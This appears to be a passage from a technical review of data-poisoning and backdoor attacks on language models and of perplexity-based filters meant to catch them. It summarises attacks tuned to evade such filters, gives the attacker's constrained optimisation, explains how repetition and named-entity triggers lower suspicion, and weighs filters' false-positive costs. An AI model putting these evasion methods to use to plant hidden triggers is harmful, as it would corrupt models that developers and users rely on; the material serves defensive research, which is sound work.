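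*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* uses perplexity to detect and correct mislabelled preference pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that a label is wrong from perplexity, response length and how strongly the model prefers one response. Both methods address unreliable labels in general, and an attacker who chose which pairs to flip could make the errors harder to find than accidental ones.

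Injected pairs contain new text, but it can be as fluent as the responses about Gibble. Wu and colleagues trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the chosen response expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without that view. Both models learned to prefer the chosen response in nearly all of these pairs, although they expressed the view less reliably when answering new prompts. The two responses differ mainly in opinion, so perplexity might not separate them.

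Some developers even select for low perplexity. To train on text that resembles what the model already writes, *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) keeps only pairs in which both responses are about as predictable to the model as its own answers. This rule would tend to keep poison written by a similar model and drop clean responses written by people.

*AdvBDGen* (Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test, but it scores the prompts instead of the responses. It studies an attack that rewrites some prompts and flips their labels without changing any response. The trigger is a paraphrase that differs from prompt to prompt. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 58% for a fixed trigger.

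Pathmanathan and colleagues computed the perplexity of the prompts with GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. They plot the results but don't report detection rates. Random phrases and the triggers from an earlier study raised the perplexity noticeably, but the paraphrases and a fixed sentence, "Now answer the question", did not. Counting repeated word sequences across the dataset revealed the fixed sentence but not the paraphrases. The counting also missed fixed triggers made of rare words, though these had high perplexity.

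## Poisons built to satisfy a perplexity limit

The summaries that promoted Gibble had low perplexity because a language model wrote them, although the researchers set no limit on it. In other attacks, low perplexity is a condition that the poisoned text has to meet. An attacker can impose the condition in four ways:

- Write many candidates and discard the ones with high perplexity.
- Limit how far the perplexity may rise above that of the original sentence.
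- Subtract a penalty for high perplexity from the score that the attack maximises.
- Train a text generator against a detector, rewarding text that the detector misses.

All four are versions of one constrained problem:

maximise B(x), subject to PPL(x) ≤ τ and D(x, x₀) ≤ ε

Here x is the poisoned example and x₀ is the text it started from. B(x) measures how far training on x moves the model towards the behaviour the attacker wants. PPL(x) is the perplexity of x under a scoring model the attacker chose, and τ is the highest value allowed. D measures the change in meaning or grammar, and ε is the largest change the attacker accepts.

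An attacker who discards candidates checks the perplexity condition after writing them. A cap on the rise replaces that condition with PPL(x) − PPL(x₀) ≤ δ. A penalty turns the condition into a price:

maximise B(x) − λ × max(0, PPL(x) − τ)

The weight λ sets how much effectiveness the attacker gives up to avoid each extra point of perplexity. When the attacker trains against a detector, the detector's estimate of how likely x is to be poisoned replaces PPL(x).

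If every poisoned example meets the attacker's perplexity limit τ, and the defender uses the same scoring model with a threshold of τ or higher, the filter catches none of them. It can catch them only if the defender uses a different scoring model or a threshold below τ.

### A cap on the rise

In *BhashaGuard*, Layek, Kumar and colleagues (2026) poisoned three Hindi classification datasets and capped the rise in perplexity at 2.5. One attack inserts an uncommon Hindi word, and the other appends a short everyday sentence. They kept a poisoned sentence only if it met the cap and passed checks on meaning and grammar. Otherwise they kept the original.

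They aimed to poison 10% of each training set, which would be 247, 175 and 560 examples. They do not report how many sentences passed the checks or which model computed the perplexities for the cap.

In theory, such a cap should make a perplexity filter almost useless. If the filter's threshold is 100, a poisoned sentence can score above 100 only if the original sentence scored above 97.5. Suppose 5% of clean sentences score above 100 and 5.3% score above 97.5. The filter would then catch at most about 5.3% of the poison while discarding 5% of the clean data.

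The filter did much better than that. Layek and colleagues removed every training sentence that scored above the 95th percentile of clean validation sentences, then retrained. The table gives the attack success rate for each scoring model, averaged over three classifiers and three datasets.

| Trigger | No filter | GPT-2 | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommon word | 53.1% | 31.4% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
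| Appended sentence | 62.3% | 41.6% | 36.5% | 26.3% |

The filter probably removed many more than one in twenty poisoned examples, since removing so few would hardly have had this effect. Perplexity may have risen more under the filter's scoring models than under the model that enforced the cap.

A perplexity rise of 2.5 can also be large if the starting perplexity is low. Going from 100 to 102.5 adds 0.025 to the average negative log-probability per token, but going from 5 to 7.5 adds 0.41. GPT-2 splits Hindi letters into several tokens, many of them easy to predict, so Hindi sentences may start with low perplexity, which would make the same cap much looser.

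These results need some caution. The study used one random seed and reports no detection or false-positive rates. Three pairs of results from different experiments match to four decimal places in both attack success and clean accuracy, which suggests copying errors.

### A small rise in the average

In *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set no perplexity limit on their attack and measured perplexity afterwards. The attack uses the model's gradients to choose an ordinary word, such as "options", and adds it to the end of a text. They poisoned 40 of 4,000 instruction-tuning examples. The added word only slightly raised the average perplexity of 100 film reviews, measured with Llama 2 7B, and they concluded that perplexity filters would be ineffective.

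Their own test of ONION had more mixed results. This table shows accuracy on triggered inputs from Massive, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, after training with 60 poisoned examples.

| Model | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | Poisoned model with ONION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.8% | 16.5% | 92.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 93.0% | 7.5% | 92.0% |
| Flan-T5 3B | 91.0% | 16.5% | 85.0% |
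| Flan-T5 11B | 91.6% | 20.0% | 87.4% |

ONION almost completely undid the attack on Massive. On film reviews, it restored Llama 2 13B's accuracy on negative reviews to 93.0%, but the other three models reached only about 50%. Qiang and colleagues describe ONION as ineffective on most of the models, which matches the results for film reviews but not for Massive. They don't report the scoring model or threshold they used for ONION.

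The two measurements are compatible, because a stray word that barely changes a text's average can still have a high suspicion score. An attacker who limits only the perplexity of the whole text may therefore fail against a filter that scores individual words.

### A penalty in the objective

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) includes perplexity in what its attack optimises. The trigger is a name or phrase, such as "James Bond", that appears in none of the poisoned examples. Wallace and colleagues had already hidden a trigger this way, but their examples were often ungrammatical.

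Xue and colleagues penalised perplexity above a limit taken from clean data, and measured perplexity with the model under attack. They also penalised words that the model represents similarly to the trigger, and allowed only dictionary words as replacements. They planted 50 poisoned examples among 67,349 film-review texts or 13,240 tweets.

The researchers' version of ONION also used the model under attack for scoring. It averaged the fall in perplexity from deleting each word and flagged examples whose average was above the 95th percentile for clean data. Four other filters then checked for unusual predictions or gradients. The researchers removed flagged poison but kept flagged clean examples, so the results do not account for false positives.

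The table gives the attack success rate for the "James Bond" trigger on film reviews, using the RoBERTa classifier.

| Poisoned examples | Before filtering | After five filters |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the trigger | 97.3% | 14.6% |
| Hide the trigger, using the method of Wallace and colleagues | 73.2% | 15.6% |
| Hide the trigger and meet the new conditions | 93.5% | 88.1% |

For the ten models tested on film reviews, each with a different trigger, success after filtering ranged from 56.7% to 91.4%. The study gives no result for ONION alone. It does report how many of the 50 examples survived all five filters when the researchers dropped some of the conditions:

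| Conditions imposed | "James Bond" | "NLP" | "Patek Philippe" | "ACL" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low perplexity only | 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| No resemblance to the trigger | 13 | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| No resemblance, low perplexity | 23 | 33 | 32 | 28 |
| No resemblance, dictionary words | 33 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| All three | 37 | 36 | 45 | 43 |

Fluency alone gave the poisoned examples little protection, because those in the top row still contained the trigger and other filters caught most of them. The perplexity penalty helped considerably once the trigger was gone, but restricting the examples to dictionary words helped more for three of the four triggers. Adding the penalty to that restriction saved only four to eight more examples from the filters.

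Four of the five filters each flag the most extreme 5% of clean data. If they flagged clean examples independently, about 81% would survive those four, or 41 out of 50. Between 36 and 45 of the fully constrained poisoned examples survived all five. The filters therefore seem to have removed this poison at roughly the rate they would remove clean text.

### Training against a detector

Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack has no perplexity term. Their generator rewrites prompts and receives a higher reward if the meaning stays the same, a 7-billion-parameter detector recognises the rewritten prompts, and a 1.1-billion-parameter detector does not.

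Although the attack is meant to be hard to detect, it rewards recognition by the larger detector because the model under attack has to learn the trigger too. A pattern that a similar model cannot recognise would not work as a trigger. When the researchers trained with only the larger detector, the generator tended to add the same string to every prompt. The smaller detector discourages this because it easily learns to recognise a fixed string.

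At a 3% poisoning rate, the attacker alters about 2,250 of 75,077 preference examples. The rewritten prompts had about the same perplexity as ordinary ones under GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, though the study applied no perplexity cutoff.

The fluency probably comes from using a language model to write the text and rewarding it for keeping the meaning. Fluency alone did not make the attack work. The trigger was unreliable when the researchers only had a language model rewrite prompts in an informal style, and became effective once they trained the rewriting model against the two detectors.

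A defender with labelled examples of the poison could train a detector like the larger one. Without those examples, the defender does not know which pattern to look for, and perplexity does not reveal it.

### Repetition lowers perplexity

Research on attacks against document retrieval and agent memory provides more evidence about perplexity. These attacks plant text that a model reads during use rather than in training, but researchers measure fluency in the same way.

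*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to write documents that make a question-answering system give wrong answers. One term in the generator's reward is the text's negative perplexity, so that term always increases as the text becomes more predictable. The paper compares five attacks on a question about a match in the Harry Potter books. A passage of readable sentences with one stray word at the end had the highest perplexity, 94.80. An unpunctuated passage that repeatedly uses the words of the question and the answer had a lower perplexity. Confundo's passage gives the answer three times, and its first sentence lacks a verb.

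This is a single example, but the cause is well understood. A language model gives a high probability to repeating a phrase it has just read. If a 20-token sentence has a perplexity of 40 and an immediate second copy has a perplexity of 1.5, the two together have a perplexity of √(40 × 1.5), or about 7.7.

Repetition also lowers the perplexity of nonsense. If 20 random tokens have a perplexity of 10,000 and each later copy has a perplexity of 2, five copies together have a perplexity of (10,000 × 2⁴)^(1/5), or about 11. That is lower than the perplexity of much ordinary prose, although the text is not fluent. Repeated instructions similarly lowered the perplexity of the poisoned inputs in the prompt-injection study described earlier.

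In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted false information in the long-term memory of AI agents. They optimised the trigger to look like a named entity, such as a person or place, and put it in a sentence linking it to the false information. Their objective has no perplexity term, but they report that the attack still works against perplexity filtering. Names are often hard to predict in clean text too, so a filter that removed every sentence with an unfamiliar name would discard a lot of legitimate data.

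### What the limit costs the attacker

The available comparisons suggest that a perplexity limit makes an attack only slightly less effective. However, no study here isolates this effect by running the same attack with and without the limit and comparing success before filtering.

With the "James Bond" trigger, Xue and colleagues' fully constrained examples succeeded 93.5% of the time before filtering, compared with 97.3% for examples that contained the trigger. On tweets with Qwen2.5 1.5B, the drop was larger, from 92.9% to 78.7%. Removing the trigger from the text probably accounts for some of that loss.

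Their attack also did not need many more examples. It took 80 poisoned examples to reach 99% success on film reviews with RoBERTa. An attack based on machine paraphrases took 160, and one that used a fixed question as the trigger took 5,320.

Qiang and colleagues compared the ordinary word they chose as a trigger with "cf" on film reviews. On Llama 2 7B, "cf" worked better, reducing accuracy on negative reviews to 3.1%, compared with 16.1% for the ordinary word. On Llama 2 13B, the ordinary word worked better, at 2.9% compared with 17.3%. On both Flan-T5 models, "cf" had no effect, while the ordinary word reduced accuracy to 8.0% or less. An ordinary word is therefore not necessarily a weaker trigger, at least when the attacker can search for an effective one.

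The attacker's greater difficulty may be knowing enough about the target model. Xue and colleagues needed access to that model, or at least to one with the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Examples built for RoBERTa succeeded 93.5% of the time on RoBERTa but only 5.5% on BERT, which has a different tokenizer. Examples built for Qwen1.5 1.8B succeeded 97.2% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 and 7.9% on Llama 3.2 3B.

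This dependence probably comes from hiding the trigger's effect in the choice of words, not from fluency itself. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack worked on Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, even though both of its detectors were other models. Their attack instead required training the generator on a quarter of the dataset, using six GPUs.

### Changing the scoring model

An attacker who tunes text to one scoring model may exploit that model's peculiarities, so the text could have a much higher perplexity under a different model. A defender could benefit from keeping the choice of scoring model secret.

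The Hindi results show that the choice of scoring model can matter a great deal. For the appended-sentence attack on film reviews, filtering with GPT-2 cut the success rate against one classifier from 81.7% to 68.0%, while filtering with Llama 2 cut it to 20.0%. But no scoring model was best against both attacks. The study does not name the model used to enforce the perplexity cap, so its results cannot show whether detection improves when the defender uses a different model from the attacker.

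Xue and colleagues always used the model under attack for scoring. They argue that a model with another tokenizer would not react to the hidden backdoor, so the filters would have nothing to detect. That is a good reason to use the attacked model in the four filters that probe the model's behaviour, but not in ONION, which needs a language model but no backdoor. It remains untested whether scoring with GPT-2 or a newer model would have caught their examples.

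Poisoned text that reads like ordinary prose should score well under any competent scoring model. The rewritten prompts of Pathmanathan and colleagues fit this prediction, since neither GPT-2 nor Gemma 2B was used to train the generator. Changing the scoring model should therefore help mainly against text that satisfies a perplexity limit without reading naturally.

A defender could also combine several scoring models and discard an example if any of them flags it. With three models, each set to flag 5% of clean examples, the combined false-positive rate would be between 5% and 15%, depending on how often they flag the same examples.

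### Adding a lower limit

The defender could also flag text that is too predictable. How well this works should depend on the attacker's constraint:

- A reward such as Confundo's keeps pushing perplexity down, so its text may end up below the normal range. Heavy repetition would have the same effect.
- A penalty that applies only above τ gives the attacker no reason to go lower. Some examples may still have unusually low perplexity, but the constraint does not cause it.
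- A cap on the rise keeps each poisoned sentence close to its original. If the attacker starts from typical clean sentences and the cap is small, neither an upper nor a lower limit will separate them well.

Xue and colleagues list their perplexity limit as the 10th percentile of clean data. If all 50 poisoned examples met that limit, a filter that removed the 10% of texts with the lowest perplexity would catch them all, along with roughly 6,700 clean film-review texts. Some poisoned examples may exceed the limit, though, because the penalty for doing so is soft. The paper also describes the poison as lying in the "top 10%" of the clean distribution, which could mean the highest perplexities instead.

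Neither this study nor the Hindi one tested a lower limit. An attacker who expected one could require each poison to satisfy τ_low ≤ PPL(x) ≤ τ_high. A usable filter must keep most clean text, so satisfying both limits would probably be only a little harder than satisfying an upper limit alone. A lower limit would still catch crude repetition and poisons from attackers who did not anticipate it.

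### Perplexity as a measure of stealth

Researchers now use perplexity to judge attacks as well as to filter data. They had reason to report it because new attacks had to get past ONION, the best-known defence. Perplexity is also easy to compute, because a language model can score thousands of examples without human annotators.

The 2021 study of syntactic triggers compared attacks by mean perplexity and grammatical errors. Layek and colleagues use the change in perplexity as one of three "stealth metrics", along with similarity of meaning and the change in grammatical errors. Confundo includes perplexity in the training reward and also uses it to compare the finished attack with competing attacks.

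Xue and colleagues criticise the earlier method of Wallace and colleagues because perplexity-based screening can catch its poisoned examples. Qiang and colleagues likewise say that the earlier syntactic attack is easy to detect because of its high perplexity.

That second criticism conflicts with the original results, in which the fluency-screened paraphrases scored lower than normal reviews. The two studies also used different scoring models. An attack's stealth score therefore depends on how carefully the researchers prepared the examples and how they measured them.

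This practice influences which attacks appear in the literature. A researcher whose attack produces high-perplexity text has a reason to revise it before publication, or to add a fluency term. Researchers also revise attacks after testing them against other defences. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper on malicious instructions in retrieved documents, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) report that adapted versions of their attack reliably bypass existing defences.

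Perplexity filters have done poorly against recent attacks partly because of this selection. Their record is good evidence that a determined attacker can get past them, but weak evidence about how many real attackers will try. A filter may still catch stray strings or random tokens planted by someone who didn't consider it.

Low average perplexity is also weaker evidence of stealth than a low detection rate. Qiang and colleagues report an average over 100 reviews, and Confundo compares five attacks on a single question. Neither result shows how many poisoned examples a filter would catch at a given false-positive rate, and ONION's success on Massive shows that an average can be misleading. A more informative test would use a scoring model that the attacker had not optimised against, set the threshold on clean data, and report detection and false-positive rates for whole texts and for individual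 words.

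## What is lost when unusual clean data is discarded

Clean examples usually outnumber poisoned ones so heavily that almost everything a filter removes is clean, even if the filter works well. Take an instruction-tuning dataset of 52,000 examples, 52 of them poisoned, as in the experiment with slanted answers about Joe Biden. A filter's precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned:

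precision = (π × d) / (π × d + (1 − π) × f)

Here π is the poisoned share of the dataset (0.001), d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. The table applies three pairs of d and f to this dataset. Chaudhari and colleagues measured both rates for reasoning traces. Wu and colleagues measured the detection rate for MMLU questions while limiting false positives to 5%. The perfect detector is hypothetical. The last column assumes one minute to read each flagged example.

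| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 15% | 18% | 8 | 9,350 | 0.08% | 156 hours |
| MMLU questions | 2.8% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 2,600 | 0.06% | 43 hours |
| Perfect detector | 100% | 5% | 52 | 2,600 | 2.0% | 44 hours |

At the rates for reasoning traces, a reviewer would have to read about 1,200 flagged examples to find each poisoned one, compared with 1,000 examples chosen at random. Discarding the flagged examples without review would leave 44 poisoned examples in a smaller dataset and raise their share from 0.100% to 0.104%.

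Even the perfect detector flags 50 clean examples for every poisoned one. To raise its precision to 50%, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1%, which means setting the threshold above the scores of 99.9% of clean examples. Only one example in a validation set of 1,000 would score above that threshold, so the developer would need a much larger set to choose it reliably.

One minute per example is optimistic for long reasoning traces, and review helps only if the reader recognises the poison.

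### Ordinary words that ONION removes

Qi and colleagues found that ONION mistakenly deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean film-review sentence, or about one word in thirty. These were mostly rare words, with an average frequency rank of 637,106 in GPT-2's training text, compared with 148,340 for all words in the dataset.

Clean accuracy fell by 0.93 points, from 90.88% to 89.95%. The August 2021 preprint also breaks the accuracy down by the number of words removed:

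| Words removed | Sentences | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,297 | 90.3% |
| 1 | 233 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 138 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 74 | 86.5% |
| 4 or more | 79 | 74.7% |

Weighted by the number of sentences, these figures give an overall accuracy of 87.8%, which doesn't match the reported total and would be a loss of about three points. The classifier was right on only 82% of the sentences that ONION altered. That doesn't prove the deletions caused the errors, since sentences with rare words may be harder to classify anyway, and the preprint gives no accuracy for the same sentences before filtering.

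Whichever total is right, the loss is small. The classifier only has to choose between two labels, and a review usually contains several clues to the answer. A review that calls a film slow, dull and pointless is still negative without the word "pointless".

A generated answer has much less redundancy. If ONION deletes "11.40" from the training response "The 11.40 train stops at Crewe", the sentence is still fluent, but it no longer answers the question of which train to take. Likewise, "Add a teaspoon of ajwain seeds" becomes "Add a teaspoon of seeds". The rare word is often the one the user needs, and instruction tuning then trains the model to reproduce the response without it.

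Discarding the whole example avoids training on damaged sentences, but it may remove one of the few examples that mention ajwain. The effect on an average benchmark score would be too small to notice. A filter strict enough to stop MemPoison's name-like triggers would cause a similar loss.

### Which clean text is most exposed

The clearest evidence of loss is for rare words and comes from ONION's deletions. Names and technical terms are often rare, so they are probably at risk too, though Qi and colleagues did not count them separately.

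Code and scientific writing don't always have high perplexity. Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, trained a 125-million-parameter scoring model on part of the Pile, a collection of 22 kinds of text, and used it to score the rest. When they kept only the half with the highest perplexity, the shares of GitHub code, arXiv papers and PubMed Central articles each fell by at least a factor of three. Since half of all the data remained, at most about a sixth of the material from each of these sources scored in the upper half. Most of the code and papers were therefore more predictable than the typical document, and a filter that discards high scores would have kept them.

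This is probably because the scoring model had trained on plenty of code and papers, which also follow strict conventions. A scoring model trained mainly on prose could rank the same files much higher.

Exam questions show how much depends on the cutoff. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, mixed MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, into Dolma, a corpus made up mostly of English web pages. They then kept the documents with perplexities closest to the median:

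| Share of all data kept | Share of MMLU-Pro kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29.2% |
| 80% | 74.0% |
| 90% | 98.7% |

The questions were unusual but seldom extreme, so a filter that removes only the outermost tenth of the data would keep nearly all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether the questions the filter removed were too predictable or not predictable enough, because it removed both kinds.

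Perplexity filters have flagged good text in languages with little training data. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which generates training text in Indian languages, sets a separate perplexity threshold for each language at the 80th percentile of clean validation text, so a fifth of that clean text is rejected. After inspecting the results by hand, the developers raised the threshold for languages in which the filter was flagging high-quality text.

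Seo and colleagues measured how the amount of text in a language affects how much of it a filter discards. Their filter scores a document by how common its tokens are in the whole corpus, ignoring their order, and in this test it discarded the most extreme 10% of documents. When they added Chinese text equal to 1% of the English, the filter discarded nearly all of it. When the Chinese text reached 20%, the filter discarded it at about the same rate as everything else. For Turkish, the discard rate fell from 50% to 20% over the same range. Only about half of the most extreme documents are the same when ranked by perplexity as by token frequency, so a perplexity filter might give different figures, but the same effect seems likely because a scoring model trained on little Turkish cannot predict it well.

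In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters, including classifiers, perplexity models and language models that rate text, on web text in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen favoured the mainstream variety. Because this count combines different types of filter, it shows a problem with filtering in general but doesn't give a rate for perplexity filters.

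Part of the difference may also come from how Deas and colleagues found the texts. They took web texts to which an automatic classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8. When annotators checked texts from another corpus that the same classifier had scored this highly, they found features of African American Language in fewer than a third. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names, which are reasonable to filter out.

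In a further test on material from known sources, 12 of the 16 filters favoured tweets over hip-hop lyrics, and most favoured transcripts of everyday speech over both. The lyrics result is the closest evidence here on poetry. Seo and colleagues mention that a filter might discard a poem with unusual syntax, but they tested only invented technical terms, and only with their token-frequency filter. That filter kept every 512-token passage with six such terms and 67% of those with nine. Perplexity filters may also discard second-language writing, because its word choices and grammar can raise its perplexity, but there appears to be no direct evidence of this for filters on training data.

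### Perplexity filters and quality classifiers

Developers also filter training data with learned quality classifiers, which can reject different text than perplexity filters do. Unlike a perplexity filter, a classifier needs examples of bad text. Developers train it on good and bad documents, and it estimates which group a new document resembles.

Seo and colleagues found that a classifier built with fastText, a lightweight tool for sorting text, gave well-written news articles a 0% chance of being high quality and some nonsensical scripts a 100% chance. Its good training examples came from question-and-answer datasets and its bad ones from ordinary web pages, so it had probably learned to recognise the question-and-answer format. There is no reason to expect a perplexity filter to reject news in particular, provided that its scoring model was trained on some.

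*Rethinking KenLM* (2024) found that KenLM, which predicts each word from the few words before it, worked better than fastText when both were trained on the same data. KenLM runs on ordinary processors, so developers can use it to score a whole web crawl, which would be too expensive with GPT-2 or a larger model.

KenLM's perplexity and Ankner and colleagues' scores mean different things because the models were trained on different text. High perplexity from a model trained on Wikipedia means that a document is unlike Wikipedia, whereas high perplexity from a model trained on a random sample of the dataset being inspected means that the document is hard to predict even for a model familiar with such data.

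### Training on what remains

Removing half the data can improve a model, but the best half to keep depends on the dataset. Ankner and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on different halves of the Pile and of Dolma. The scores below are averages over 33 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

| Data kept | Pile | Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.73 | 13.84 |
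| Lowest-perplexity half | 9.56 | 12.96 |
| Middle half | 13.50 | 15.35 |
| Highest-perplexity half | 15.62 | 14.52 |

A poison filter with its threshold at the median would keep the lowest-perplexity half of the data, which was the worst choice on both datasets. Highly predictable text includes boilerplate and repetition, which offer a model little to learn. Keeping the highest-perplexity half worked best on the Pile, even though that half would also contain any stray strings.

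The experiment compared halves of the data, whereas a poison filter usually removes a much smaller share. Removing the top 5% could do almost no harm, or might even improve the model. *When Less is More* (2023), an earlier study of web text, similarly reports that the most predictable subset produced the worst models. With its larger scoring models, of 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, keeping the middle 30% or 50% of the data worked better than keeping the middle 70%.

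Losses in particular skills may not show up in an average. Seo and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on half of Dolma, and used several methods to choose that half. For the unfiltered model, they chose it at random. The scores use the same kind of scale, but with 20 tasks.

| Selection method | Average | Commonsense reasoning | Symbolic problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 5.78 | 0.44 | 13.22 |
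| fastText classifier | 7.09 | 6.11 | 11.93 |
| Perplexity, both ends removed | 8.22 | 11.91 | 7.91 |
| Token frequency | 9.20 | 11.27 | 11.13 |

The perplexity filter raised the average by 2.4 points but cut the score for symbolic problem solving by 5.3. Most of that loss came from two tests. The score fell from 13.0 to 0.6 on a test where the model completes sequences of brackets, and from 37.1 to 25.2 on one about simple algorithms. The filter had probably removed much of the code, which makes up 13.4% of Dolma.

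Seo and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a corpus of GitHub files, where code is typical. Perplexity filtering raised the bracket score from 12.3 to 20.6 and the average over six symbolic tests from 9.51 to 11.21. A smaller model's average fell slightly, from 10.15 to 9.82. The same kind of document can therefore be an outlier in one dataset and typical of another, and a model's coding ability may depend on which dataset the filter is applied to.

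More computing power also changes the result. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a sample of raw web text with five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw sample, provided they trained on it for long enough. Mohri and colleagues estimate from this trend that leaving a 240-trillion-token web crawl unfiltered could give better results than filtering it once training uses around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

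None of the study's five filters used perplexity, but the study also added documents made entirely of random letter strings, which a perplexity filter would remove. These documents hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Adding web pages with shuffled words helped larger models.

For a developer with enough computing power, these results weaken the argument that removing odd text improves quality. They do not show whether the text is safe, because Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, and a backdoored model can also do this well. Mohri and colleagues also note that someone could construct harmful data that looks exactly like good data.

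### Perplexity in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning studies differ on which end of the perplexity ranking to keep. *Data Whisperer* (2025) selects the 1% of a dataset that best teaches a particular task. On medical instructions, school maths and dialogue summaries, the selected examples had lower perplexity under GPT-4o mini than the full data. A model that sees so few examples may benefit most from clear and typical ones. Other methods can include more variety. *PPL-Factory* (2026) adjusts its perplexity-based selection to the number of examples allowed. Training on its selections beat training on all the data for reasoning tasks and roughly matched it for language modelling.

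Practice is unsettled, and the comparison methods in recent studies keep different perplexity ranges. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) keeps the examples with the highest perplexity, while *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) keeps those between the 30th and 60th percentiles. *InstructDiff* (2026) tries the lowest, middle and highest tenths.

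These methods select the examples that teach a model most, so they may drop an example just because the model has already learned the material. *SynthCoder* (2025) gives that reason for dropping the 5% of its code-completion data with the lowest perplexity. It also drops the 5% with the highest perplexity, because code to which the base model assigns very low probability is more likely to contain errors. A poison filter is meant to remove poisoned examples, and a change in benchmark scores doesn't show whether it did. Wan and colleagues' loss filter reduced accuracy somewhat but removed half of the poisoned examples.

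### Keeping more of the clean data

A developer can remove single words, as ONION does, instead of discarding every example above the threshold. This preserves the most text and suits classification data with stray trigger words, but for the reasons above it is risky in responses that contain names and numbers.

Another option is to have a language model rewrite the whole example, as *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* does to improve weak instruction data. Rewriting would probably remove a string such as "cf", but it may not remove a bias, since the hidden preferences in Draganov and colleagues' data largely survived paraphrasing.

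Running a more resource-intensive check on flagged examples is often a better compromise than discarding them all. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (2024) does this when choosing examples for people to label. It keeps low-perplexity text and uses a quality score to decide which of the rest to drop.

Suppose a second check catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly rejects 10% of clean ones. Run on the examples flagged by the perfect detector from the opening example, it would remove 47 poisoned examples and 260 clean ones, raising precision from 2% to 15%. A person could read all 307 in about five hours. Run on the examples flagged by the filter for reasoning traces, the same check would remove seven poisoned examples and 935 clean ones. The 44 poisoned examples that the filter missed would never reach the second check.

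Human review works best as the last step, on a few hundred examples rather than several thousand. Reviewers can restore text that automatic checks reject, such as an unusual name or a line of dialect, but they need to know the language and subject or they may reject it too.

Setting a separate threshold for each language spreads the false positives more evenly. Suppose 46,800 clean examples are in standard English and 5,200 are in another language. A single threshold that flags 2% of the English examples and 32% of the others flags 936 and 1,664 examples respectively. Separate thresholds that each flag 5% also flag 2,600 examples in total, but 2,340 are in English and 260 are in the other language.

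| Group | Clean examples | Removed by one threshold | Removed by separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 46,800 | 936 | 2,340 |
| Other language | 5,200 | 1,664 | 260 |
| Total | 52,000 | 2,600 | 2,600 |

The total is the same, but the smaller group loses 5% of its examples instead of nearly a third.

Some developers already set separate thresholds for each collection or language. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes perplexity filtering of scanned documents, in which software often misreads letters. The developers inspected each collection and set its threshold at the point above which such errors became common. The threshold was 2,310 for American Stories and 1,500 for Eurovoc, so applying 1,500 to both would have removed American Stories documents the developers wanted to keep. *FineWeb2* (2025) adapts simpler rules, such as limits on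 average word length, to each language. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more, so a limit designed for English would reject normal text in both.

Separate thresholds need enough clean text in each group. With 40 validation examples, only two lie above the 95th percentile, and one odd example can move the threshold a lot. If chat logs have the highest threshold, an attacker can also place a stray trigger in a chat log to get it past the filter. Separate thresholds don't help against poison that already scores low, such as the biased responses in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*.

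## Other detection signals compared with fluency

A fluency filter uses only the wording of an example, which helps little when the poison is well written. Other detectors use more information, such as how a second model would answer or how an example changes the model in training. The developer has to supply that information:

| Signal | What the developer needs | What it can add to a fluency filter |
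|---|---|---|
| Reaction to small edits | Two ready-made language models | Some triggers carried by style or syntax |
| Disagreement with a reference model | A model for the same task that lacks the same backdoor | Fixed phrases added to responses |
| Shape of the gradient | The model to be trained, with access to its parameters | Unusual outputs, whatever the trigger |
| Influence on behaviour | Checkpoints from training on the suspect data, and suitable test questions | Fluent examples that shift opinions |
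| Rated quality | A capable language model to rate every example | Answers that the attacker's slant has made worse |
| Text anomalies | The suspect dataset and a guess at how much of it is poisoned | Unusual content that does not raise perplexity |

### Small edits to a text

The method closest to a fluency filter still relies on a language model's probabilities. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, developed a detector called NETE. It hides about 10% of the words in a text, has one model fill the gaps, and has GPT-2 score the original and the edited version. After repeating this with different words, it computes:

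d = ln p(original) − average of ln p(edited versions)

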